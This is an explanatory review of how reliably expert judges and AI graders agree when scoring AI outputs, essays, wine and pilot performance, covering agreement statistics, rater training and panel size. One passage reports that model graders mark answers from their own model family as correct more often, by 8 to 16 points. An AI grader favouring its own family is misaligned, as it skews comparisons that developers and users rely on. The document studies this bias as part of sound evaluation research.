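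Chance accounts for much of this agreement. Graders who tossed a coin would agree half the time, and graders who each independently picked the human's work at random 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time. Correcting the 70.8% for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.42 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Patwardhan and colleagues thought kappa less suitable because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores and would have been informative.

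Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that these models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win the comparison. Graders who nearly always prefer the human's work will also often agree by chance. Agreement is therefore likely to be lowest when the AI does about as well as the human, which is when a developer most needs a reliable verdict.

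*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a similar method for research ideas. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety experiments. Estimated human agreement on the 92 pairs in the final test is 77%, a little over halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement.

The 77% is not directly comparable with the 71% for professional work, because the researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team also kept only the labels that researchers said they were highly confident in, which would have removed many close calls. Two researchers independently judging a random pair of proposals would probably agree less often. When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

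### Clinical answers, empathy and financial reports

Doctors agreed more when they had a reference answer to compare with. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 medical questions. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or said they lacked the expertise to judge it. They worked alone, with no practice session or discussion. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61.

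That kappa is well above the roughly 0.36 for the physicians who marked AI medical replies in the HealthBench data. The reference answer probably raised agreement by turning part of the task into checking. Leaving out skipped answers may also have raised it. The median physician skipped about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, so the kappa omits some of the cases where disagreement was most likely.

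In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts read 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the supportive messages, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement about AI output, but developers want many of the same qualities in a chatbot. The experts answered 21 questions from four published or new ways of assessing empathy. Their median weighted kappa was 0.58, with values for individual questions and pairs of experts ranging from 0.11 to 0.84. The experts had little or no training in applying the questions, so Kumar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on the agreement experts could reach.

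Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, found almost no agreement among five annotators, whom Mohsin calls experts. They scored 1,050 AI answers to questions about the annual reports of seven large US technology companies, rating relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Mohsin calculated a separate intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for each quality for each of the five AI systems. The 25 results ranged from −0.079 to 0.119, so one annotator's score was almost no guide to another's.

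The answers may not have differed much in quality, since the five systems' overall averages were all between 3.92 and 4.08. Nearly all the average scores in the paper are multiples of 1/21, and there were 21 company reports with ten questions each. This suggests that each annotator gave a system one score per report, not one per answer. If so, each ICC is based on only about 21 items and is very imprecise.

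Even so, all five annotators gave Gemini the lowest average score for conciseness. Judges who disagree about single answers can still agree about which system is wordier, because an average over many answers is much less noisy than one score.

### A study with much higher agreement

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 for a single judge in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 AI models. The invented user began with worries about online privacy and ended convinced that the AI was an ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students, not practising clinicians, rated the 449 replies. The main scale had four stages, from treating the user's beliefs as ordinary questions about technology to consistently treating them as signs of a mental health problem.

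The students' shared training can't fully explain their agreement, because the same four people agreed much less on other scales. Their single-judge ICC was 0.62 for how much factual information a reply gave about technology, 0.37 for emotional support and 0.28 for general information about mental health. Training may still help, but it doesn't account for the differences between these studies, since the psychiatrists agreed poorly after practising together and Philipp's physicians agreed fairly well without any joint practice.

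The wording of the question seems to matter more. The table compares two questions that the same judges answered in each study.

| Study and measure | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues, alpha | Is the answer correct? 0.60 | How difficult is the question? 0.21 |
| Kumar and colleagues, weighted kappa | Does the reply explore the person's experiences? 0.76 | Does it communicate an understanding of them? 0.29 |
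| Sterna and colleagues, ICC | How far does the AI treat the beliefs as a clinical problem? 0.82 | How much does it explain about mental health? 0.28 |
| Jafari and colleagues, ICC | How well does the reply reflect what the user said? 0.30 | How clear is it about the AI's limitations? 0.09 |

Kumar and colleagues found that the experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the writer intended or how the reader would feel. The psychiatrists were a partial exception, because they had different ideas about what counted as a disclaimer. Judges can point to a disclaimer too, but asking about such concrete features only helps if they all define them the same way.

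Measured agreement also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. In the delusion study, one model reached the highest stage on 26 of the 30 days while four models never left the lowest, a difference that is hard to miss. Within each of those four models' conversations, alpha was close to zero or negative because nearly every reply got the lowest score, although Sterna and colleagues note that the students agreed most on these models.

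A rough calculation suggests that the spread of the replies doesn't fully explain the difference in agreement. With the students' ICC of 0.82, noise made up 18% of the variation. If the replies had been half as spread out, with the same noise, their variance would have fallen to a quarter and the ICC would have been 0.205 ÷ (0.205 + 0.18), or 0.53. The spread would have to shrink to less than a third of its size for the ICC to fall to the psychiatrists' 0.27. The students' ratings were probably also less noisy relative to their scale.

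The effects of wording and spread are hard to separate, because a feature that is plainly present or plainly absent also produces widely spread scores. The 0.82 may also be slightly too high, because the students rated consecutive replies from the same conversation, and a shared impression of a model on one day could have carried over to the next.

One of the four students scored more harshly than the others. That student's weighted kappa with each of the other three was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among those three. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four scores, which limits the influence of one unusual judge.

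### Whether the disagreement is error

Jafari and colleagues argue that the three psychiatrists in their study disagreed because they were applying different but defensible approaches to their profession, and that the average of their scores matches none of these approaches. They therefore reject the usual response to disagreement among judges here, which is to assume the differences are noise, collect more ratings and average them.

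The evidence comes mainly from interviews held after the scoring. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. The third emphasised cultural context. If these approaches caused the disagreement, a larger panel would only give a more precise average of the approaches its members happened to take.

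The scores for boundaries support part of this argument. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, which looks like a strict rule rather than random variation, so averaging would not remove it. But the interviews suggest that the psychiatrists were answering different questions, since the third required an explicit disclaimer and the first did not. A rubric could ask separately whether a reply has a disclaimer and whether it suggests professional help, and these two psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers. They might still disagree about how much a disclaimer matters, but the developer could then decide that openly.

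Sterna and colleagues had a similar problem and largely solved it. At first the four students had to flag replies that told the user to stop talking to the chatbot and see a professional. Their alpha was 0.17, and one student flagged 38% of replies while another flagged 6%. Some had flagged any reply that recommended treatment. The team then asked separately whether the reply recommended professional help and whether it told the user to limit or stop using chatbots. Two coders applied the new definitions to 43 replies, with a kappa of 0.68 for the first question and 0.90 for the second. The check was small and used different judges, but it suggests that much of the original disagreement came from the definition.

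Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may have come from missing information. One said of rating a reply, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who would treat the same patient identically could score a reply differently if one pictured an isolated teenager and the other an adult already in therapy. A short description of the user would reduce that disagreement.

The interviews are weaker evidence about the other qualities. The psychiatrists explained their scores afterwards, so they may have described principles they had not applied consistently. There was also only one psychiatrist for each approach, so nobody can tell whether the approach or personal habit explains that psychiatrist's scores. A better study would recruit several psychiatrists who share an approach and check whether they agree more with one another than with psychiatrists who take other approaches.

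Jafari and colleagues also argue that the third psychiatrist had a coherent view of AI replies as less helpful and more dangerous, but their argument depends on a doubtful reading of the harm scores. Another psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, perhaps because a single overall impression determined both.

Averaging can hide disagreement, as the totals in wine competitions do. On boundaries, the third psychiatrist's scores lower the average but hardly affect which reply comes out ahead, because they are nearly all the same. If a developer used the averages to train a model to prefer the better of two replies, this psychiatrist's standard, the strictest, would have almost no influence on the result.

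Keeping the individual scores avoids this loss and takes no extra work. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that a human review any reply on which the experts disagree widely. But their claim that better measurement could not resolve the disagreement is too strong, because at least some of it seems to come from an ambiguous question.

### Experts seldom judge the same output twice

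Having the psychiatrists score the same AI output again a month later, without seeing their first scores, would show how much of their disagreement comes from stable standards. If their scores barely changed, the disagreement would mostly reflect consistent differences in how harshly they score and which outputs they rate higher, as the argument about different approaches predicts. Large changes would mean that part of the disagreement comes from each psychiatrist scoring differently on different occasions, which can happen whatever their approach to psychiatry.

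The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so their self-consistency could not be measured, and the studies of professional work, clinical answers, empathy, financial reports and delusions don't report it either. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training AI with human feedback, most of which did not even report agreement between raters in their methods.

One likely reason is that comparisons can take over an hour, as they did for the professionals, so repeating them to measure noise may look wasteful. But a test can repeat only some of them. In the handwriting study, ten of every 100 comparisons were repeats, and the same proportion would have added only 36 replies to each psychiatrist's 360. The repeats would have to come long after the originals, though, because experts may remember a text.

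Researchers also seldom compare the experts' verdicts with anything outside the panel. Kumar and colleagues could do so for some questions, because the people who had described their problems had also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of these questions, the experts' median weighted kappa with the recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained online workers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and online workers may both have rated generously out of politeness. The result still suggests that experts can agree with one another about whether a message is comforting without agreeing with the person it was meant to comfort.

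### Automated graders

Expert judgement is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work. They usually check these automated graders by comparing their grades with experts' grades. The OpenAI team's automated grader agreed with a human grader 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than two human graders agreed with each other.

Treating agreement between two humans as the highest score a grader could reach makes the grader look closer to perfect than it is. Suppose two experts are choosing between two pieces of work, and each makes the wrong choice at random 20% of the time. They will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a grader that always made the right choice would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

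Physicians also agreed more with a majority verdict than with each other. The mean kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. Philipp and colleagues used 0.71 as the benchmark for their nine automated graders. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' majority, so it did about as well as a typical physician on this task.

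However, high average agreement can hide a bias. Philipp and colleagues tested five model graders on their own answers. Four marked those answers correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. This could change which model wins a comparison. The graders also rarely reported that they couldn't judge an answer. Seven of the nine skipped at most about 0.5% of answers, and their rates mostly stayed flat as the questions got harder, while the physicians skipped more.

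Automated graders tend to do best where experts agree. In the empathy study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60, close to the experts' own 0.58, and it was generally higher on the questions where the experts agreed. Research proposals were harder to judge. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least as well roughly 4% of the time.

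An automated grader may also apply a different standard from the experts. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. Three trained people rated each of 60 explanations, and their agreement, measured as a single-judge ICC, was about 0.5. In one case, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model explained that the interviewer was astonished. The people gave this explanation an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the automated grader gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. The grader also gave 59 of the 60 explanations full marks for coherence, so that score did little to distinguish them.

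Comparing scores alone can miss differences in judgment. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that an automated grader's scores were comparable to those of medical experts, but the experts' comments showed systematic differences in how they judged the replies.

When developers train a grader on expert labels, it also learns the experts' habits. A grader trained only on the strictest psychiatrist's scores for boundaries could give every reply a 2 and match 92% of those scores. If half the training scores came from that psychiatrist and half from a colleague who would have given the same replies a 4, predicting 3 would minimize the squared error, though neither of them would give that score.

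Occasion variation, by contrast, has no pattern for a grader to learn, so it mostly averages out with enough labels. With only a few, the grader may mistake an expert's slips for a rule. Slips in the labels that developers use to test a grader also make it look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels on a pass/fail test are slips, a grader that is always right will score only 90%. A bias that the experts share makes a grader that copies it look better than it is, because that grader will score higher on the test than one that avoids the bias.

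## Which training and screening of judges reduced noise

Organisations that depend on expert judgement can try to reduce noise before any scores count by training the judges, rewriting the criteria, or testing the judges and dropping those who do badly. Most of the research on these methods comes from workplaces, language exams and airlines, where one person's opinion often decides whether somebody passes.

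### Frame-of-reference training

Two managers may score the same employee differently because they have different ideas of what good work looks like. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give them a shared standard. A trainer explains each quality on the rating form and describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score. The trainees score a recorded performance, and the trainer then shows them the score a group of experts agreed on and explains the reasons for it.

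Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled earlier studies to compare frame-of-reference training with three other methods: warning judges about common errors such as leniency, familiarising them with the qualities on the form, and teaching them to observe and take notes. Frame-of-reference training most improved the accuracy of ratings, and observation training most improved the accuracy of what judges noticed, according to Baker and Dismukes (2002), in *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues*.

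*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy was among the accuracy measures that improved most. It correlates a judge's scores for several people on one quality with the experts' scores for the same people, so trainees could do well on it and still mark everyone too low. All these studies measured accuracy as closeness to the scores that experts agreed on, and those experts may share a bias.

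McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested which part of the training works. They thought weak control groups had made it too easy for earlier studies to show improvement, so they designed a more demanding control group. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. The instruction about standards increased agreement among judges but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Trainers with limited time should therefore probably spend most of it on practice examples and feedback.

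Experienced professionals may gain less from training, perhaps because they already have firm standards. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. Maniar found no significant effect of the training, though a trial this small could have missed a moderate improvement.

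### Essay raters

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied 16 raters of essays for UCLA's English placement exam, half of them inexperienced. They rated overlapping selections from a set of 60 essays before and after training. A statistical model estimated each rater's severity and how predictable the rater's scores were after accounting for severity and essay quality.

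Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less predictable than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more predictable, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle took this as support for the view that training is better at making raters consistent with themselves than at making them give identical scores.

However, the model measures self-consistency only indirectly. It is based on the assumption that all raters rank the essays in the same order, so a rater who always gives extra credit for vivid vocabulary looks unpredictable, even if that rater would repeat every score. The training may therefore have reduced pattern differences, occasion variation or both. All 16 raters took the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from rating more essays.

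The language-testing researcher Eckes reports that other studies of language exams also found differences in severity after training, and that in one study these differences persisted in groups of raters for three years. But organisers can correct for severity fairly easily after the scoring. If judges score enough of the same items, organisers can estimate how far each judge is from the average and adjust the scores. In the memo example, they would subtract a point from Judge A's scores and add a point to Judge C's.

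### Flight instructors

Airline instructors grade how crews in a flight simulator handle problems such as a nose wheel that won't retract. The instructor sits behind the crew, and also runs the simulation and plays the part of air traffic control. Baker and Dismukes divide grading into noticing what the crew did, judging how well they did it and weighing those judgements to reach a grade. Instructors can differ at each step.

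Airlines usually calibrated their instructors in workshops. A class graded the same videos, compared grades and discussed the differences, but each class sets its own standard with this method. If one class settled on a grade of 2 for a crew and another settled on 3 for the same crew, the instructors within each class would agree perfectly, but a real crew's grade would depend on which class its instructor had attended.

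Baker and Dismukes wanted every class to use the same expert grades, which airlines call gold standards. *CRM Assessment* (Baker, 2002), a report to NASA, recommended this method for the whole airline industry. The evidence came mainly from other workplaces, because no airline had yet tried the combination of frame-of-reference and observation training that Baker proposed.

*Improving Rater Calibration and Performance in Aviation* (Holt, Hansberger and Boehm-Davis, 2002) reports three years of work with a regional airline. The researchers developed five measures of agreement, used them to give instructors feedback, and collected data from two of the airline's fleets. Baker and Dismukes describe the results as positive but note that the study did not directly compare different kinds of training. The study is therefore good evidence that an airline can monitor its instructors' agreement over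 several years, but weaker evidence that this training improved it.

Instructors still miss weak performances. In Halldale's *Are Your Instructors Aligned?*, Frank Steiner, who runs the company conavitra, reports that only 67.7% of 2,600 instructors who watched a scenario recognised that the pilot needed more training. Two of these instructors, picked at random and grading independently, would agree about 56% of the time (0.677² + 0.323²).

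### Vocational assessors

Greatorex and Shannon, who worked at the Cambridge exam board, also tested whether a workshop made their ten retail assessors agree more. The assessors judged eight of the 16 portfolios before the workshop and the other eight afterwards. In the workshop they discussed their verdicts with one another and with staff from the awarding body, and assessed role plays of a shop assistant serving customers.

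The assessors could choose "competent", "not yet competent" or "insufficient evidence". The table shows how often two assessors gave the same verdict on a portfolio, calculated from the published counts.

| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 75% | 53% |
| Same verdict, if "insufficient evidence" counts as "not yet competent" | 87% | 77% |
| Verdicts of "insufficient evidence" | 6 of 76 | 14 of 80 |

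Greatorex and Shannon concluded that the workshop had a limited effect on agreement, but the counts suggest that agreement fell. Part of the fall came from assessors choosing "insufficient evidence" more often, a category some thought overlapped with the other two. The second set of portfolios may also have been harder to judge, although the researchers had matched the sets for ability. The study had no comparison group. Still, the figures give no evidence that the workshop increased agreement.

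All ten assessors agreed that discussing the first four portfolios was useful for standardising their decisions, but judges' opinions of their own training are poor evidence that it worked.

Such exercises also seem to have been rare. In a survey for *Two heads are better than one*, 82% of training centres said they had tried to standardise their assessors' judgements. But Greatorex and Shannon found that centres tended to standardise paperwork and procedures, and hardly any of the ten assessors they studied had done a similar exercise before.

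*Two heads are better than one* cites a more encouraging example from Scotland, in research by Black and colleagues. Assessors of a communication course found the criteria hard to interpret, so they set up a network to discuss them, which led to a shared understanding and better reliability. Regular discussion over a long period may work better than a single day, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

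### How long training lasts

A grading project may run for months, so it matters whether the effect of training fades. Baker and Dismukes listed this as an unanswered question in 2002. They also didn't know whether calibration in a classroom would carry over to the simulator, where instructors have other tasks while grading. Maniar measured the surgeons' agreement again after a delay, but the trial found no significant effect of training, so it can't show how quickly such an effect wears off.

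US airlines that train pilots under the Advanced Qualification Program have to check their instructors' calibration periodically. An AI developer could do the same by having experts score the same few examples every week and retraining them if their scores diverge.

### Splitting a verdict into criteria

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with several narrower ones, and works best when those are about things the judge can observe. In Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002), *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance*, two trained instructors rated 45 helicopter crews in a simulator and agreed well on how a crew responded to a specific event, such as icing. By contrast, Eckes reports that differences between judges accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in scores when judges had to infer something, such as a person's overall achievement or character.

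Splitting a verdict into separate criteria helps less if judges interpret those criteria differently. In *Assessing at the borderline* (2008), Martin Johnson asked six assessors to judge one health and social care portfolio against the official objectives. On two of the objectives, their verdicts ranged from fail to merit. One tutor gave the lowest or joint-lowest grade on all four objectives they graded, so the separate objectives did not remove that tutor's severity. The case is extreme because Johnson chose a portfolio that a senior moderator had already identified as borderline.

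Judges can also agree on every criterion and still disagree overall. One flight instructor might care most about how the crew divided the tasks, and another about the plan they chose. Baker and Dismukes cite evidence from Holt and colleagues that instructors' overall grades may not depend mainly on the behaviours they record. If so, a more detailed form adds work but has little effect on their overall grades.

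A fixed rule for combining the answers removes this source of disagreement. In Baker's course materials, for example, a crew gets the lowest teamwork grade for an event if the instructor marks three or more of the listed behaviours as not performed. Johnson cites the psychologist Donald Laming's argument that adding up separate signs gives more accurate diagnoses than a clinician's overall impression.

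But some rules make noise worse, such as requiring a candidate to pass every criterion. Suppose a candidate meets all ten criteria for a certificate, but each assessor wrongly fails each criterion 3% of the time. Two assessors will agree on each criterion 94% of the time. If the candidate has to pass all ten, each assessor will pass the candidate only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), and the two will agree on the final result only 61% of the time. An average score would be less sensitive to one mistake, but it would also let a good score on one criterion make up for a dangerous failure on another.

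National Vocational Qualifications had an all-or-nothing rule and typically required more than a thousand separate judgements. According to Greatorex and Shannon, Alison Wolf found that assessors made overall decisions instead of following the rule.

### The numbers on the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity. The students used the scales in random order.

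Li and colleagues report the ICC for the average of all 12 students, which was at least 0.94 on every scale. A standard formula converts it into the ICC for one student:

single-judge ICC = panel ICC ÷ [number of judges − (number of judges − 1) × panel ICC]

| Scale | ICC for one student | ICC between the students' average and the models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
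| 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best on both measures and the 0 to 10 scale did worst. Judges could use fractions on all three scales, so the shorter scale didn't do better by forcing them into fewer categories.

The scale on which students and models agreed most also varied by task. It was 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for open-ended chatbot answers. Each task had only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

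The choice of scale probably matters much less than the question being asked. For one student, the gap between the best and worst scales was 0.08, whereas the ICCs of the psychology students who rated replies to a deluded user differed by more than 0.5 between questions. Li's raters were not experts in the subjects they scored, so the advantage of the 0 to 5 scale may not hold for doctors or lawyers.

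### Screening judges

Organisers can also try to pick judges who are already reliable. The statisticians Jing Cao and Lynne Stokes proposed measuring a wine judge's bias, discrimination and variation. Bias is how far the judge's scores are above or below the average, discrimination is how well they separate good wines from poor ones, and variation is their random scatter. Measuring discrimination guards against choosing judges who look consistent only because they give every wine much the same score.

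In Hodgson and Cao's test for accrediting wine judges, each judge unknowingly tastes the same wines more than once. Organisers decide how many neighbouring awards count as the same verdict, then calculate how often a judge would pass by luck. Their choice makes a large difference, for example when a judge tastes four silver-standard wines three times each and the verdicts vary by the amount Bodington found typical at the California State Fair.

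| To pass, all three awards for each wine must be | Typical judge passes | Random guesser passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| The same or from two neighbouring levels | 71% | 1.4% |

The guesser in this calculation chooses gold, silver, bronze and no award equally often. Both versions reject nearly all guessers, but the strict one also rejects nearly all typical judges. Hodgson and Cao's finding that few judges passed therefore depended partly on where they set the standard.

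Bodington's method in *Rate the Raters* needs no repeat ratings, but it could exclude a judge who consistently holds a minority view, such as the psychiatrist with the strictest standard for boundaries.

Screening is only worthwhile if judges who do well on the test also do well later. Among Hodgson's wine judges, consistency in one year did not predict consistency in the next. Even if the true correlation between years were 0.4, about the highest value plausible given his data, screening would help only modestly. The half of the judges who were most consistent in the test year would be about 0.8 standard deviations more consistent than average that year, but only about 0.3 the next.

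A longer test would identify good judges more reliably. With Hodgson's four triplicates, the typical error in a judge's measured noise is about 25%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 50 items judged twice. Few organisers could ask for that in one session, but they could spread the repeats over normal work and update each judge's record as results come in. Items with known answers would also expose judges who repeat the same mistakes, as one handwriting examiner from a group with less formal training did.

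### Agreement on the wrong standard

Training may teach every judge the same mistake. Suppose a medical guideline has changed, and two thirds of the doctors on a panel still consider the old dose safe. A group discussion might persuade the others to agree with them. Screening for agreement could remove the doctors who knew about the change. Either way, the panel would agree more often but be less accurate.

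The experiment in *Rater training* is a mild version of this, since instruction improved agreement but made raters no more accurate than the control group. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Baker and Dismukes noticed that several airlines required instructors to justify very high or very low grades in writing, but not middling ones. Instructors who avoid the extra work by giving middling grades will agree more often, but their grades will be less informative about the crews.

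Using the same expert scores in every class keeps the classes' standards from diverging, but it does not protect against mistakes by the experts who set the scores. To guard against those mistakes, organisers need hidden control items whose answers do not depend on the trainers' opinion, such as AI replies with a planted wrong dose. They should choose errors that the trainers have not discussed, and compare trained judges with untrained ones.

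Control items also need to include sound work, because a judge who rejects everything will catch every planted error. A few items give only a rough estimate of one judge's accuracy. A judge who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If organisers plant one error in every 50 replies, to keep errors realistically rare, the judge would have to read 1,000 replies to see 20 errors. Testing whether training works for a whole group is much quicker, because organisers can combine the results of many judges.

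Some standards, such as whether a reply is too cold, can't have control items with known answers, because the experts are there to make that judgement. If the experts disagree, training them to agree means choosing one view over another, so the developer should decide which view to adopt before the training starts.

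## Which panel designs reduced noise

Training and screening aim to make each judge less noisy. Organisers can also reduce noise by asking several judges about the same item and combining their verdicts, so that some errors cancel out. The benefit depends on how closely the judges agree, whether they make the same mistakes and how the organisers combine their verdicts.

### How much averaging helps

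Suppose each judge's scores have a variance of 1 and any two judges' scores correlate at r. Each score then has a part that all the judges share, with a variance of r, and a part peculiar to one judge, with a variance of 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the shared part as it was, but the peculiar parts partly cancel, and their variance falls to (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is the shared part as a proportion of the total:

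panel reliability = r ÷ [r + (1 − r) ÷ k] = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. It also gives the expected correlation between the panel's average scores and those of a second panel of the same size and kind. In Ashton's review, the average correlation between wine judges was 0.34, so a panel of three should reach (3 × 0.34) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61, and a panel of eight should reach 0.80.

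| Agreement between two judges | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 8 | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2 |

A small panel is therefore enough when judges agree moderately well. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two raters scored consultations by an AI system and by human audiologists. The ICC was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school counselling experts rated the same 24 sessions. The ICC was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of all four.

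A small panel does little to reduce noise when its judges hardly agree. The three psychiatrists who rated AI replies for boundaries had a single-judge ICC of 0.087, and averaging their ratings raised it to only 0.223 (Jafari et al.). By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 42 psychiatrists. These psychiatrists disagreed partly about what the question meant, so rewriting it would be an easier way to improve agreement.

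These panel figures don't test the formula, because the ICC for an average is calculated from the single-judge ICC with that same formula. It can also be calculated for a panel larger than any that rated the same item. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling sessions in which AI systems played both parts. On four of the five scales, the ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 for one expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the average of all 15. But only eight to ten experts rated each transcript, as the paper states. For nine experts, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76.

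A real test of averaging compares the averages of separate groups of raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people and language models rate meaning, reports that the average of two raters correlated at 0.65 with the average of four others, and the average of three at 0.70. These results are close to the values of about 0.64 and 0.69 predicted from the single-rater agreement that the paper's projections imply.

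Averaging should also bring scores closer to outside evidence of quality. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) compared marks on 150 English essays, each marked by 17 examiners, with the same pupils' results in English coursework. The correlation was 0.48 for one examiner's marks, 0.56 for the average of two and 0.66 for the average of all 17. In theory, such a correlation rises with the square root of reliability. The increase from one examiner to two implies a correlation of about 0.50 between single examiners' marks, which would predict 0.66 for 17, matching the observed figure. Ashton (2011) also argued for averaging wine judges' scores in *Improving Experts' Wine Quality Judgments: Two Heads Are Better than One*.

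A pilot can show how many raters a project needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI models, set a target reliability of 0.75 and planned a pilot on 30 drawings. In an earlier collection, agreement between raters on the creativity of drawings was 0.39, and at that level five raters would be enough. The project chose 12, the number needed if agreement between two raters is only 0.20. It also counted differences in how severely raters scored as noise.

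### Why a steady panel can differ from another panel

*Evaluation of wine quality using a small-panel hedonic scaling method* (Lawless et al., 1997) compared the repeatability of single tasters and panels. Six tasters' repeated scores correlated at 0.53 on average, while their panel's average scores correlated at 0.90. Correlations between different panels were lower, at 0.66 to 0.77.

The gap arises because a panel that repeats a tasting brings the same personal preferences each time. Suppose 30% of the variation in one taster's scores comes from opinions that all tasters share, 23% from that taster's stable preferences and 47% from variation between occasions. One taster's scores on two occasions then have a correlation of 0.53. Averaging six tasters leaves the shared 30% unchanged but divides the other two parts by six, to about 4% and 8%. If the same six taste again, both the 30% and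 the 4% repeat, and the correlation between the panel averages is 0.81. If six different people taste, only the 30% repeats, and the correlation is 0.72.

The model's 0.81 is lower than the 0.90 that Lawless and colleagues found. Even six tasters with identical preferences would reach only 0.87, so chance or some influence common to all six may have raised the 0.90 a little. The three-taster averages in Gawel and Godden's study are limited as evidence in the same way, because that study also measured repeats by the same people.

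If an AI developer has three doctors grade one version of a chatbot and three others grade the next, part of any difference in scores will come from the doctors' preferences. Using the same three doctors for both versions removes much of this effect, but a chatbot tuned to please them might do less well with anyone else.

### The limit set by shared errors

Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. If each judge's errors have a variance of v and any two judges' errors correlate at c, then:

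error variance of the average = v × [c + (1 − c) ÷ k]

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays, so the error variance never falls below c times that of a single judge. Dividing v by this quantity gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)c]

At c = 0.3, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. No panel can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for information sources in general.

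The Spearman–Brown formula cannot reveal this problem, because it counts everything the judges share as quality. Suppose 0.24 of the wine judges' agreement of 0.34 reflects quality and the other 0.10 reflects a shared preference for dark wines that is unrelated to quality. The formula still gives a panel of eight a reliability of 0.80, and the reliability would approach 1 as the panel grew. But the panel's correlation with true quality would be 0.75 with eight judges and could not exceed 0.84 (the square root of 0.24 ÷ 0.34) with any number.

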